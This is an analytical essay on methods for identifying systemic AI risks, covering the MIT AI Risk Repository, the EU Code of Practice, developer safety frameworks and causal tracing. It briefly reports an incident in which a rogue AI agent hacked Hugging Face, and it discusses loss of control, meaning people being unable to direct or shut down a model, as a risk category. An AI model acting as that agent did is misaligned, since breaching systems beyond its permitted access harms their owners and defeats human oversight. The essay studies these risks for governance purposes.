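Gipiškis and colleagues object that the Repository's two taxonomies do not cleanly separate cause from effect. The causal taxonomy is supposed to cover causes and the domain taxonomy effects, but the domain "AI system safety, failures and limitations" can also count as a cause. So can several subdomains of other domains. Competition between developers, for example, hurts people only when it leads to something else, such as the release of an unsafe model.

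The team files each entry under the single most relevant subdomain, even when several apply, and this affects the counts. Suppose a framework warns that a loan model trained on too little data will treat immigrants unfairly. One person might file this under lack of robustness and another under discrimination, and the choice could change which subdomains the framework appears to cover.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) offers a possible reply. It treats the causal taxonomy as a record of why an incident occurred and the domain taxonomy as a record of what harm it caused, and notes that a database can use both at once. The team intended the taxonomies to work this way. Using both helps with an incident that has already happened, where the harm is known, but "governance failure" still does not describe a harm.

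As an alternative, Gipiškis and colleagues propose one taxonomy for harms and another for the sources of risk. Unlike the Repository's causal taxonomy, the second distinguishes isolated failures from failures of a whole system. Their example is the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden and temporary fall in share prices. Trading algorithms contributed to it by reacting to one another, although each was working as intended. The causal taxonomy could record that AI systems caused the crash unintentionally after deployment, but harm from a single faulty chatbot would fit the same description. However, their list of harms includes autonomous weapons and automated decision-making, which are causes of harm.

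Mixing causes and effects is a minor problem for someone searching for risks. "Competitive dynamics" is a useful prompt whether it is a cause or an effect, and Gipiškis and colleagues consider the completeness of a list more important than its organisation. The objection matters more when people count entries, compare frameworks or decide which harms to measure.

### What published lists leave out

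The argument for pooling is strongest if authors overlook different things. If they read the same papers and worry about the same problems, their lists will have the same gaps, and merging the lists will not fill them.

The selection of risks in these frameworks is clearly not random. About 63% of them mention unfair discrimination, but only 7% mention multi-agent risks. The 2024 version of the Repository had no subdomain for multi-agent risks, although Google DeepMind's grid had already exposed that gap in the literature. The Repository added one after enough people had written about the subject, and all five frameworks that now cover it date from 2024 or later.

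Supporters can reply that the Repository is a living database. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) records four versions in sixteen months, and the latest includes two taxonomies built from reports of real incidents (499 for one, 135 for the other). According to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026), many general taxonomies of AI risk grew out of the need to label incidents. Incidents can reveal harms that no author predicted, but they are little help with a catastrophe that has not happened or with slow damage that nobody reports as an incident.

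Between 2024 and 2026, the number of entries more than doubled, while the number of subdomains rose from 23 to 24. This could mean that the taxonomy already covers nearly everything in the literature, or that its categories are broad enough to fit almost anything, as when the framework on animals was put under "environmental harm". To tell which is right, someone would have to check how often a new entry describes something that no earlier entry in its subdomain had described.

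The rules for choosing documents narrow the pool further. The team excluded documents that weren't in English, because they lacked the resources to find and translate them. They also excluded taxonomies limited to a single sector or place, and documents that discuss sources of risk only in abstract terms. Slattery and colleagues advise people with a narrow interest, such as medical diagnosis, to use a specialised taxonomy as well. That is sensible for a hospital, but leaving out single-sector taxonomies is a more serious problem for systemic risk, because a crisis often starts in one sector and then spreads. A detailed taxonomy of AI risks in banking could be the best place to learn how a lending model might bring down several banks, but the Repository's rules would exclude it.

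The Repository also does not record how likely or severe a risk is. It lists both plagiarism and pandemics, and ranking risks by how often frameworks mention them would only show which ones authors like to write about. A defender can fairly answer that these judgments belong to the next step, risk analysis. The team planned from the start to have experts set priorities and to examine what companies do, and the resulting studies use the same subdomains.

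The missing interactions are harder to excuse, because an interaction can itself be a risk. In the loan example, the subdomains would put the faulty update under lack of robustness and the business closures it causes under inequality, separating them as the PESTEL headings do. Uuk and colleagues note that links between risks could make those risks more likely and more severe, but their lists also leave out most of the links.

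### Whether people sort risks alike

Other organisations already use the Repository's vocabulary. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported incidents, hosts both taxonomies. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), by researchers at MIT and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, maps more than a thousand laws, policies and similar documents onto several taxonomies, including one of AI risks. Work on this scale would be much harder if every group had its own categories.

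Shared labels are useful only if people apply them in the same way, and Slattery and colleagues have not tested whether outsiders do. A single team member sorted each entry and discussed it with colleagues where necessary. The team reports that two reviewers agreed on 21 of 23 trial records at an earlier stage, when they were deciding whether to include a document, but that decision is easier than choosing among 24 overlapping subdomains. About 13% of entries never received a subdomain, because they were too vague or did not describe a risk.

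Small signs of drift have already appeared. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents in the news, uses the Repository's seven domains but has 25 subdomains. It also drops the "other" option from the causal taxonomy, which leaves eight possible combinations of entity, intent and timing. The Repository's team used "other" for between 20% and 30% of entries in each of these three parts, whereas people labelling incidents for *RiskNet* must always choose a specific category.

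Even the numbering varies. The *Patterns* article that describes the MIT AI Risk Repository lists cyberattacks and weapons as subdomain 4.2 and fraud as 4.3, but the project's main web page, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, swaps the two numbers. An auditor who reports that a company has dealt with "4.2" could mean either subdomain.

Testing the categories would take fairly little work. Several outsiders could sort the same hundred risks using only the published definitions, and researchers could measure their agreement with the statistics that Larosa and colleagues used for severity scores. If agreement were low, two companies could report the same coverage of the 24 subdomains even though they had looked for quite different things.

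## The case for a short list of severe risks

A company that has filled in all 24 of the Repository's subdomains still has to decide which risks to study and how thoroughly. Supporters of a short list want AI developers to concentrate on the few risks that are most severe and most closely tied to what a model can do. With a long list, the same specialists have to cover so many subjects in the weeks before a release that they may learn little about any of them.

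Assessing a systemic risk takes a lot of work under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign as a way of complying with the EU AI Act. Its chapter on the most advanced models, published online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a full assessment of every systemic risk the developer identifies. The developer writes scenarios, gathers background information, tests the model, works out how harm could happen, estimates its probability and severity, and keeps monitoring after release. The testers need expertise in the risk as well as in AI, and outside evaluators normally have to run tests too. For most risks and test methods, the Code suggests allowing at least 20 working days. At that pace, one team taking the risks one at a time would need 80 working days for four risks and 480, or about two years, for 24. More teams could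 finish sooner, but each would need experts in a different field.

Developers also have an advantage in studying some risks. Before release, only the developer and the people it gives access to can test whether a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen or copy itself to another computer. Developers have no such advantage in predicting how AI will affect wages, because that depends largely on who buys the model and how they use it.

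The most severe risks may also be impossible to manage by learning from mistakes. If a model treats some loan applicants unfairly, a regulator can find the error and have the bank correct it, although some people will already have been harmed. Other high-risk industries developed their safety practices by learning from accidents. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that this is impossible if the harm is irreversible or global, as it could be with an AI-assisted biological weapon.

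Some developers select risks on similar grounds. According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI and Meta require a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The shortage of senior accountants in the earlier example might be severe, but it would fail the last criterion because it would build up over ten years and a government could train more people.

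The argument from cost applies more to analyzing risks than to identifying them, because writing a risk down takes minutes and the expense comes from testing it. A company could therefore search widely and then choose a few risks for close study. The Code is meant to combine a wide search with a short list.

### Two routes to a list of risks

Under Measure 2.1 of the Safety and Security chapter, signatories identify risks by two routes. One is an open search in three steps:

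1. The company lists risks that could come from its model and could be systemic. It starts from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.
2. It analyses the nature and sources of those risks.
3. It decides which of them are systemic risks stemming from the model.

In the first step, signatories must draw on about a dozen examples in Appendix 1 of the chapter, including major accidents, public mental health, privacy, the environment, economic security, concentration of power and illegal content. Another example, "non-human welfare", should prompt a company to think about animals, which the Repository's subdomains do not do.

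For the second step, the appendix lists 37 possible sources of risk. Fourteen are capabilities, such as long-term planning. Ten are propensities, or behavioural tendencies, such as discriminatory bias. The other thirteen concern the model's setting and how people can use it, such as the number of users or the level of human oversight. To analyse a risk's nature, the company considers the conditions in the Act's definition of systemic risk. It also considers whether the risk grows with the model's capabilities or reach, develops quickly, sets off other risks, is hard to reverse, or allows a few people to do disproportionate damage.

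The other route involves no search. Every signatory must assess four "specified systemic risks":

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks: the model helps to bring about attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons much easier to design or acquire;
- loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence: the model makes large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks possible;
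- harmful manipulation: the model makes it possible to distort beliefs or behaviour strategically, by targeting large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions.

The open search is meant to catch risks outside these four. Suppose a company learns from its users that many lonely people have come to depend on its chatbot. Nobody is trying to manipulate them, so the problem fits none of the four risks. But public mental health is one of the examples the company has to consider, along with incidents, near misses and what it learns from monitoring its models after release. It must also run open-ended tests that could reveal unexpected behaviour. It has to repeat the whole process before it places another model on the market, unless parts of an earlier assessment still apply.

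The risk could still drop out at the third step, because the Act's definition covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities. If older and weaker chatbots have the same effect on lonely people, the company could conclude that the risk does not qualify. If newer models make people much more dependent, it would have a reason to keep the risk. (Critics say that EU law also misses risks that arise between systems.)

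Signatories must study each risk they identify in depth, with scenarios, tests and monitoring. This gives them an incentive to drop doubtful cases and identify fewer risks.

The Code also has stricter rules for judging the four specified risks than for judging others. For each of the four, a company must define measurable risk levels based on what the model can do, including at least one level that the model has not reached. For other risks, it may use different criteria if such levels do not suit the risk. This flexibility makes sense for chatbot dependence, which no single capability measures well, but it gives the company more freedom to decide what is acceptable.

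### How six listed risks became four

The list was longer at first. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and their *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) named six risks that signatories would have to treat as systemic. The table shows what happened to each risk in the final version, published in July 2025.

| First draft, November 2024 | Final Code, July 2025 |
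|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Specified risk, which now includes accidents as well as attacks |
| Cyber offence | Specified risk, limited to large-scale, sophisticated attacks |
| Loss of control | Specified risk, with a fuller definition |
| Automated AI research and development | A risk source, and a possible cause of loss of control |
| Persuasion and manipulation, including large-scale misinformation | Specified risk, limited to strategic manipulation; false content is an example for the open search |
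| Large-scale discrimination | An example for the open search; bias is also a risk source |

The open search for further risks became compulsory as the list became shorter. Signatories "may identify further systemic risks" in the first draft, but in the final Code they "will identify" them through the three steps. A company could have ignored concentration of power under the first draft without giving a reason, whereas the final text requires it to consider the subject at least once.

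The drafters revised the Code after receiving 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) described risk identification as "selecting and further characterising" risks significant enough to justify further work. This wording moved part of risk analysis into identification, since companies would have had to guess how severe risks were before analysing them.

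The duty to explore became narrower in one respect. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* required companies to do "significant amounts of exploratory work" and to look for new risks as well as gather evidence on known ones. The final Code still requires open-ended testing, but as part of analysing a risk the company has already identified. Such tests may well reveal something new, but tests for cyberattack risks are unlikely to reveal that users are becoming dependent on chatbots.

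The drafters had also asked how to treat child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. Both became examples for the open search. Lawmakers later dealt with them more directly by prohibiting AI systems that generate such material. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the prohibitions apply from 2 December 2026. Supporters of a short list can point to this as a sensible division of labour, because developers do not need to rediscover a harm in a risk assessment if it is already clear enough to ban.

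### The objection that the list follows the wrong evidence

Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, objected in *EU AI Act* (2024), its response to the first draft, that the list drew effort away from more likely risks. It expected most large-scale harm to be unintentional and to come from businesses using immature AI in critical settings. One of its examples was faulty AI-written code causing a worldwide computer outage like the one that a failure at the security company CrowdStrike caused in 2024. Another was an AI system that summarises people's histories to decide who receives unemployment benefit.

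Hugging Face assessed all six risks. It considered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks remote, and loss of control speculative and not clearly defined. In its view, manipulation depended too much on context to be tested in a model alone, and automated AI research was at most a factor in other risks. It found more specific accounts of harm only for cyber offence and discrimination, and considered even these hard to link to measurable features of a model.

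Hugging Face also objected to where the list came from. Several large developers already had safety policies on these subjects, so Hugging Face argued that they would accept the list easily, while people worried about other harms would struggle to get attention. It also argued that the list would hurt smaller developers, which rely on shared research and could not easily pay for their own work on risks with little agreed evidence. Hugging Face instead proposed categories based on how harm happens, such as unsuitable use in critical settings, and wanted independent researchers to lead the work using information from developers. The company has an interest in the matter because small and open developers use its platform, but that does not make its argument wrong.

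From the first draft on, the Code's drafters wanted stricter measures for "uncertain risks of severe harm". On this view, weak evidence is no reason to set a risk aside if the harm could be extreme. The final Code also cites the precautionary principle for cases where science cannot yet support a complete assessment. A rule that favoured well-documented risks would favour harms that have already happened over catastrophes that have no precedent.

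Events since 2024 have also weakened part of the objection. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that a rogue OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. One such incident is far from a catastrophe, but it makes loss of control harder to dismiss as speculation.

Supporters also argue that the Code goes beyond what companies already do. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, considers the Code's standard of risk management far beyond current industry practice. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, an article in AI Frontiers, makes a similar point about risk identification, where companies have to consider specific types of risk, along with a model's tendencies and access to tools as well as its capabilities.

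Hugging Face's point about unintentional harm is harder to answer. The final Code partly addresses it by listing major accidents and critical infrastructure among the examples for the open search, and unreliable performance and inappropriate use among the sources of risk. Whether an outage caused by AI-written code would count still depends on the meaning of "high-impact capabilities". Hugging Face considers a system to have such capabilities if its seller markets it as able to write secure code for critical infrastructure. In their statement on the final text, the Code's chairs asked the Commission to apply the duties only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. On their reading, a company could leave out bugs that any ordinary coding model might introduce, even if many hospitals ran the code.

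A short list does not guarantee good assessments of the risks on it. Biological risk is one of the four, but *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the research organisation GovAI, describes evaluations that are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ so much. GovAI attributes this partly to the discretion that companies have under the current requirements. Supporters of a short list could take this as a reason to get four risks right before adding more, but it also means that assessments do not yet have all the depth that these supporters promise.

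### What developers' own frameworks cover

Many leading developers publish a safety framework, a policy that explains which severe risks they track and what they will do about them. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, compared the Code with the frameworks of eight developers in November 2025. It found no public framework for three of the eight, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

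A month later, Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI published ratings of twelve frameworks. They scored each framework from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The table combines the institute's descriptions of five frameworks with Stelling and colleagues' scores for risk identification.

| Developer | Main risks in the framework | How it looks for unknown risks | Score |
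|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement; further research on autonomy, nuclear and radiological risks | Adversarial testing and rewards for reporting flaws | 32% |
| Anthropic | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, autonomous AI research; cyber operations under evaluation | No specific measures before release, though general testing may help | 26% |
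| Meta | Cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons | Workshops with experts to identify new catastrophic outcomes | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, cyber, harmful manipulation, AI research; misalignment on an exploratory basis | Promises to keep assessing whether other areas pose severe risks | 22% |
| xAI | Malicious use, loss of control | No dedicated process | 22% |

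Most of these risks fall under the Code's four headings, and none matches its broader examples, such as public mental health, the environment or concentration of power. Stelling and colleagues found that only one of the twelve frameworks, Google DeepMind's, covered all four of cyber offence, weapons, manipulation and loss of control, for which the study's example was AI research. Anthropic had left out persuasion because it judged the capability "not yet sufficiently understood". Under the Code, that is no longer a sufficient reason, because every signatory must assess manipulation.

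The median score for risk identification was 16%. Even a company that copied the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would reach only 47%. Most companies gave little reason for leaving risks out. Cohere, an exception, excluded radiological, nuclear and self-replication risks, arguing that the studies behind them used immature methods. Hugging Face had made much the same argument against the Code's first draft.

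Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies between 0 and 10% on finding previously unknown kinds of risk. These scores are hard to reconcile with the Future of Life Institute's account of Meta's workshops, whose stated purpose is to find new catastrophic outcomes. The criterion may explain part of the difference, because Stelling and colleagues looked mainly for open-ended attempts to make a model misbehave. But a score near zero seems harsh if the institute described the workshops correctly. Both comparisons still suggest that companies give far more detail on known risks than on the search for new ones.

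Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scores describe written promises rather than what companies do, and they deliberately set a high standard. A company may search for risks more widely than its framework indicates. SaferAI had also helped one of the twelve companies, G42, write its framework. The documents have changed since the ratings. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025 and a new version of its main policy in February 2026.

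It is at least possible to write a framework that combines a short list with an open search. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote a sample framework based on the Code and Californian law. It covers the four specified risks and includes a structured process for identifying others.

### How the Commission applies the duties

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information and access to models, require companies to reduce risks, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and have a model withdrawn. But the Commission calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and reserves its formal powers for when discussions are not enough. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August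 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55 of the Act, which requires them to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU.

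The Commission presents the duty as broader than the four specified risks. Its enforcement announcement, which the Greek copyright organisation OPI republished, gave those four as examples of large-scale harm and added threats to fundamental rights. The AI Office has also encouraged signatories to learn from how people use their models. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) describes a July meeting at which officials explained how data on use after release can contribute to risk assessments. Such data could reveal problems like chatbot dependence that no one had listed.

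The AI Office may struggle to check how well companies search for risks. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to Stan. A year earlier, the Code's chairs had called for a hundred people in the AI Office's safety unit. They had also warned that nobody there was responsible for tracking developments at the frontier of AI and working out what they meant for its work. Yet the open search relies partly on what the AI Office tells companies about new risks.

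The public can see even less. Signatories give the AI Office their full frameworks and model reports, but they have to publish summaries only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. Their public statements may also focus on the specified risks. Anthropic, in its statement on the Code, singled out catastrophic risks, particularly from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An outsider who finds nothing about mental health or concentration of power in a published summary cannot tell whether the company dismissed these risks after careful study or barely considered them.

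Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that even the AI Office lacks a clear view of such judgments, because companies do not have to disclose them as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy of the choices behind safety claims, such as what counts as safe and when to stop testing. The Code already partly addresses this problem by requiring its signatories to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and give this information to the AI Office on request. Officials could therefore ask a company why it dropped a risk from its first list.

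## The case for tracing causes and interactions

A company can have a good reason for each risk it drops from its list and still overlook how those risks combine. People who favour causal tracing see this as a weakness of every method that sorts risks into categories. In their view, connections make a risk systemic, as when one failure causes another, many organisations make the same mistake at once, or the damage makes the original problem worse. Sorting can hide these connections. A list of what went wrong in a banking crisis could correctly include bad mortgages, falling share prices and failed banks without explaining why mortgage losses brought down banks that had hardly lent to home buyers.

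Tracing causes means starting from an event or a harm and repeatedly asking what leads to what. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, draw on finance, where researchers have long distinguished the breakdown of a whole system from the breakdown of its parts. They argue that defining systemic risk only by the capabilities of single models, as they think the EU AI Act does, contradicts decades of this research.

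### Four levels of connection

Hacker and colleagues compare definitions of systemic risk from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems, and find four recurring features. The harm affects a large part of a system. It can be collective, meaning more than the sum of what individuals suffer. It may be irreversible, and it spreads through connections that make it hard to predict. They then describe four levels at which AI can cause such harm:

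- single model: many organisations rely on the same model, so a bias in a leading language model can affect hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time;
- several models: separate models fail in similar ways, often because developers trained them on similar data, and may make a falling market fall further by all reacting alike;
- model and platform: a platform spreads or amplifies what a model produces, as when Grok, xAI's chatbot, produced intimate images of people without their consent on a large scale on the social network X;
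- model and institution: an institution builds a model into important decisions, as when police forces use predictions based on biased records to decide where to send officers.

A team that goes through these levels has to ask who else uses a model, what data other models learned from and where the outputs go. In the loan-screening example, the team would learn from the first question that most banks buy the same model. The levels overlap, though. The shared model belongs to the first level, and also to the fourth because lending decisions depend on it. If each bank trained its own model on the same credit records, the case would move to the second level, and the banks might still refuse the same creditworthy applicants. The overlap does little harm as long as people use the levels to prompt questions rather than to count risks.

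### Discrimination, false information and the environment under EU law

Hacker and colleagues check whether three contested harms count as systemic under the Digital Services Act, the EU AI Act and their own four criteria.

| Harm | Digital Services Act | EU AI Act | The four criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale discrimination | Yes, the Act names non-discrimination | Yes, despite mixed evidence on whether advanced models are more biased | Yes |
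| Hallucinations (false statements by a model) | Yes, but only where a very large platform or search engine uses the model | Doubtful, because newer models make fewer | Yes, if they are widespread |
| Environmental damage | Yes, on a broad reading, because it affects health and fundamental rights | Yes, because the most advanced models use disproportionate resources | Yes |

Most of the difficulty under the AI Act comes from the requirement that a systemic risk be "specific" to high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues consider three readings. The first, that the type of risk must be new, could exclude many risks, because older models can also support cyberattacks or spread disinformation. The second requires only that the risk come from abilities that advanced models have, such as writing text, so even hallucinations qualify. Hacker and colleagues would like the law to be that broad,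 but conclude that a middle reading prevails, under which the risk must be significantly greater in the most advanced models.

On this reading, a harm can stop counting as systemic because models improve. In one study that Hacker and colleagues cite, the hallucination rate fell from 40% for GPT-3.5 to 29% for its successor, GPT-4 (both now long out of date). The total harm could still grow if people trusted newer models more and used them for more decisions. Hacker and colleagues use a similar argument to include discrimination, since people use the most advanced models in more areas. For hallucinations, they see only a narrow case for inclusion, based on how convincing newer models sound. It is not clear why wider use should be a reason to include discrimination but not hallucinations.

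All three harms meet the four criteria, so the comparison supports the claim that the AI Act is too narrow more strongly than the claim that the criteria are about right. The criteria do exclude isolated errors. When ChatGPT falsely linked a Norwegian man to child murder, the harm to him was serious, but Hacker and colleagues would not call it systemic if such cases stay exceptional. They set no threshold at which errors stop being isolated.

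Risks can also go unassessed under both laws. When a very large search engine incorporates an AI model, the AI Act presumes that the engine's risk management under the Digital Services Act covers the model too, unless significant other risks emerge. But the developer may measure how often the model makes mistakes, while the search company looks for illegal content. Neither would necessarily assess the effects of the search engine showing the same mistake to millions of people. Hacker and colleagues want companies to assess how the model affects the platform's risks, how the platform affects the model's risks, and which risks arise only from combining the two.

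### Environmental harm beyond the data centre

Under the environmental heading of a PESTEL checklist, a team can correctly note that data centres use a lot of electricity and water, consider the heading complete, and still miss the systemic risks. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), an expert assessment from the German computing society Gesellschaft für Informatik, defines these as risks that arise mainly when AI becomes part of other industries and infrastructure, rather than from AI's own use of resources.

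Rebound effects are one example. Suppose AI plans delivery routes so well that each delivery takes 20% less fuel. Deliveries become cheaper and faster, so customers order 30% more of them. Total fuel use then rises by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). A team that measured only the route-planning model's electricity use, or only fuel per delivery, would miss this increase.

Other effects take longer to appear. People interviewed about the oil and gas industry told Schön and colleagues that AI could keep fossil fuel companies competitive for longer, much as fracking gave them access to reserves they could not use before, and that operators of some new data centres want a direct gas connection. AI would then help companies produce gas while also creating demand for it. A checklist entry on data-centre energy covers the gas that data centres burn, but not the gas that AI helps extract for other users.

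To find such effects, Schön and colleagues divide the analysis into three levels:

- structural conditions: the circumstances that shape AI, such as concentrated economic power, weak regulation, pressure to grow and secrecy about how systems work;
- risk amplification mechanisms: the ways in which harm spreads or grows, such as rebound effects, dependence on earlier choices and the building of AI into infrastructure;
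- manifested impacts: the harm that people can observe, such as exhausted resources, pollution and the loss of local and Indigenous knowledge.

In the delivery example, competition for customers is a condition, the rebound effect is the mechanism, and higher emissions are the impact. A list of harms would normally include only the emissions. Conditions can also strengthen each other. For instance, a few rich companies may lobby against environmental rules. Weak rules make pollution profitable, which gives the companies a reason to keep it secret.

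The evidence for all this is uneven. Schön and colleagues did not follow a systematic review protocol, and one author selected the sources. Their six interviews, two for each of three case studies, serve only as illustrations. They consider rebound effects among the best-supported mechanisms, but the industrial case they call clear, Meta, concerns AI's own energy use rather than its effect on another sector. Meta's electricity demand for AI kept rising despite large efficiency gains because the gains encouraged new uses. Their assessment also concentrates on harm, so it doesn't show whether AI's effects on other industries are harmful on balance. This matters less for identifying risks, because a team only needs to know that the number of deliveries is worth asking about.

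### Combining a taxonomy with pathways

Tracing can work alongside taxonomies. Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace use probabilistic risk assessment to map the sequences of events that could lead to an accident and estimate how likely and how severe each one is. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) combines this method with a five-layer taxonomy.

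The top layer has four categories. Three describe where a risk can start: an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge of high-risk subjects, and its tools and access. The fourth covers the harm that can result to individuals, society or the natural world. The second layer divides these categories into ten groups, such as reasoning and agency, and the third divides those into more specific aspects, such as situational awareness and social cohesion. The lower layers contain clusters of related hazards and then individual hazards.

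Wisakanto and colleagues aim for comprehensive coverage only in the top three layers. They fill the lower two with examples, and assessors have to add hazards that suit the system they are studying. This division is sensible because a list of abilities and areas of life may come close to complete, but nobody can list every way a system could do harm. Even with a complete set of starting points, assessors could still miss some of the paths that lead from them.

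Assessors build the paths forward from a capability, asking step by step what it could lead to, and backward from a harm, such as mass manipulation of the public, asking what would have to happen first. They can describe what happens between the steps using a list of "propagation operators", which are ways a risk spreads or grows. These include accumulation, in which small harms add up, and correlation, in which a system that makes related decisions for many users can cause harm that accuracy tests do not reveal. In one example from Wisakanto and colleagues, a system makes biased medical diagnoses, other healthcare providers adopt similar models, and medical practice adapts to rely on them, until one group of patients is at a disadvantage across the health system.

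Assessors then rate the likelihood and severity of each path in broad bands. The likelihood bands range from about one in ten or higher down to less than one in a trillion. If team members still disagree after discussing their reasons, they use the highest well-founded estimate, whereas the earlier PESTEL study of climate services averaged its assessors' scores.

Organisations choose how deep an assessment goes, and only some of the deeper versions require assessors to examine pairs of aspects or apply the propagation operators. A company in a hurry could therefore skip the parts that matter most for systemic risk. The method also assesses one AI system at a time. Wisakanto and colleagues call for further research on failures correlated across several systems, so for now their method is better suited to a single model that all banks share than to separate models with the same fault. Experts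 from other high-risk fields who reviewed the framework liked the two-way tracing. But the workbook for applying the framework was still in initial user testing in 2025, and the paper does not compare the risks the framework finds with those other methods find.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, takes a simpler approach to six commonly discussed catastrophic risks. Chin sketches a path for each one, from a hazard through an event to its consequences, and describes it along seven dimensions:

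- intent: whether someone means to cause harm;
- competency: whether the AI succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful;
- entity: whether humans, AI or both cause the harm;
- polarity: whether one AI agent is involved or several;
- linearity: whether harm follows a direct path or involves feedback and cascades;
- reach: whether the harm extends to outsiders;
- order: whether the harm is a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier effect.

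The dimensions can show that very different risks need similar treatment. For example, Chin classes both gradual loss of control over AI and conflict between states as non-linear, and recommends studying such risks with methods that examine whole systems. Some classifications are hard to accept. Chin lists attacks with biological or nuclear weapons as harming mainly those directly involved in the activity, although most victims would be bystanders. Chin acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective and that each path shows only one scenario.

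### From a software update to a credit shock

The PESTEL scan spread the effects of a faulty loan-screening update over five headings. The table instead follows one causal chain. The chain is illustrative, and any step might not happen.

| Step | What happens | Would a list of domains prompt it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The vendor releases an update that misreads the income of self-employed people. | Yes, under "technological" |
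| 2 | Most banks install it in the same week, because they buy the same model. | No, because a shared supplier harms nobody by itself |
| 3 | A sound business that one bank refuses gets the same answer from the others. | Only in part: "economic" suggests refused loans, but not that every bank refuses the same people |
| 4 | Businesses that cannot borrow pay their suppliers late. | No, because the harm passes to firms that never applied for a loan |
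| 5 | Some suppliers miss payments on their own bank loans. | No, because the loss returns to the banks |
| 6 | The vendor retrains the model on recent data. It treats small firms as riskier and refuses more of them. | No, because the model's decisions have changed the data it learns from |
| 7 | Banks that have lost money cut lending to everyone. | Yes, under "economic", but without the steps that led to it |

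A participant in a PESTEL workshop might think of any of these steps, but the headings do little to prompt steps 2, 4, 5 and 6. The "correlation" operator, by contrast, leads to steps 2 and 3, and asking what happens next leads to steps 4 and 5. Participants are likely to find step 6 only if someone asks whether the model's decisions affect its future data.

That loop can matter more than the original error. Suppose the update causes 1,000 wrongful refusals, and the missed payments that follow cause another 500. Those 500 cause 250 more, and so on, for a total of 2,000. If each round were 90% as large as the one before, the total would be 10,000. In general, if each round is *r* times as large as the previous one and *r* is below 1:

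total refusals = refusals in the first round ÷ (1 − *r*)

If *r* is 1 or more, refusals keep growing until something outside the loop stops them. The software error is the same in every case, so a team that records only the error cannot tell whether it will cause a minor problem or a crisis.

Diagrams can help trace such chains. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes two that match the two directions of tracing. An event tree starts with an event, such as the update, and branches wherever a safeguard could work or fail. A fault tree starts with the harm and works back to combinations of causes. In this case, self-employed people across the country lose access to credit if the update is faulty, most banks use it, and nobody catches the error in time. Engineers call the smallest combination of failures that can cause the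 harm a "minimal cut set". Since this one needs all three failures, preventing any of them stops the harm from happening this way. For example, the banks could install updates at different times, which is easier than ensuring that no update is ever faulty.

Touzet and colleagues warn that published estimates of AI risk tend to overlook how the probability of one event depends on another. If one bank misses the error, the others are more likely to miss it too, because they may all rely on the vendor's tests. Multiplying the banks' separate probabilities of missing it would therefore underestimate the risk, as in the earlier example of an applicant who tries three banks with the same model.

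### Where to start and when to stop

If every event has five possible consequences, a causal chain of four steps can unfold in 625 ways, many of which will lead to nothing important. Combinations add more possibilities, since the ten groups in the second layer of the taxonomy by Wisakanto and colleagues form 45 pairs and 120 sets of three. The researchers accept that assessors cannot work through all the larger combinations, and suggest collecting known and imagined examples instead.

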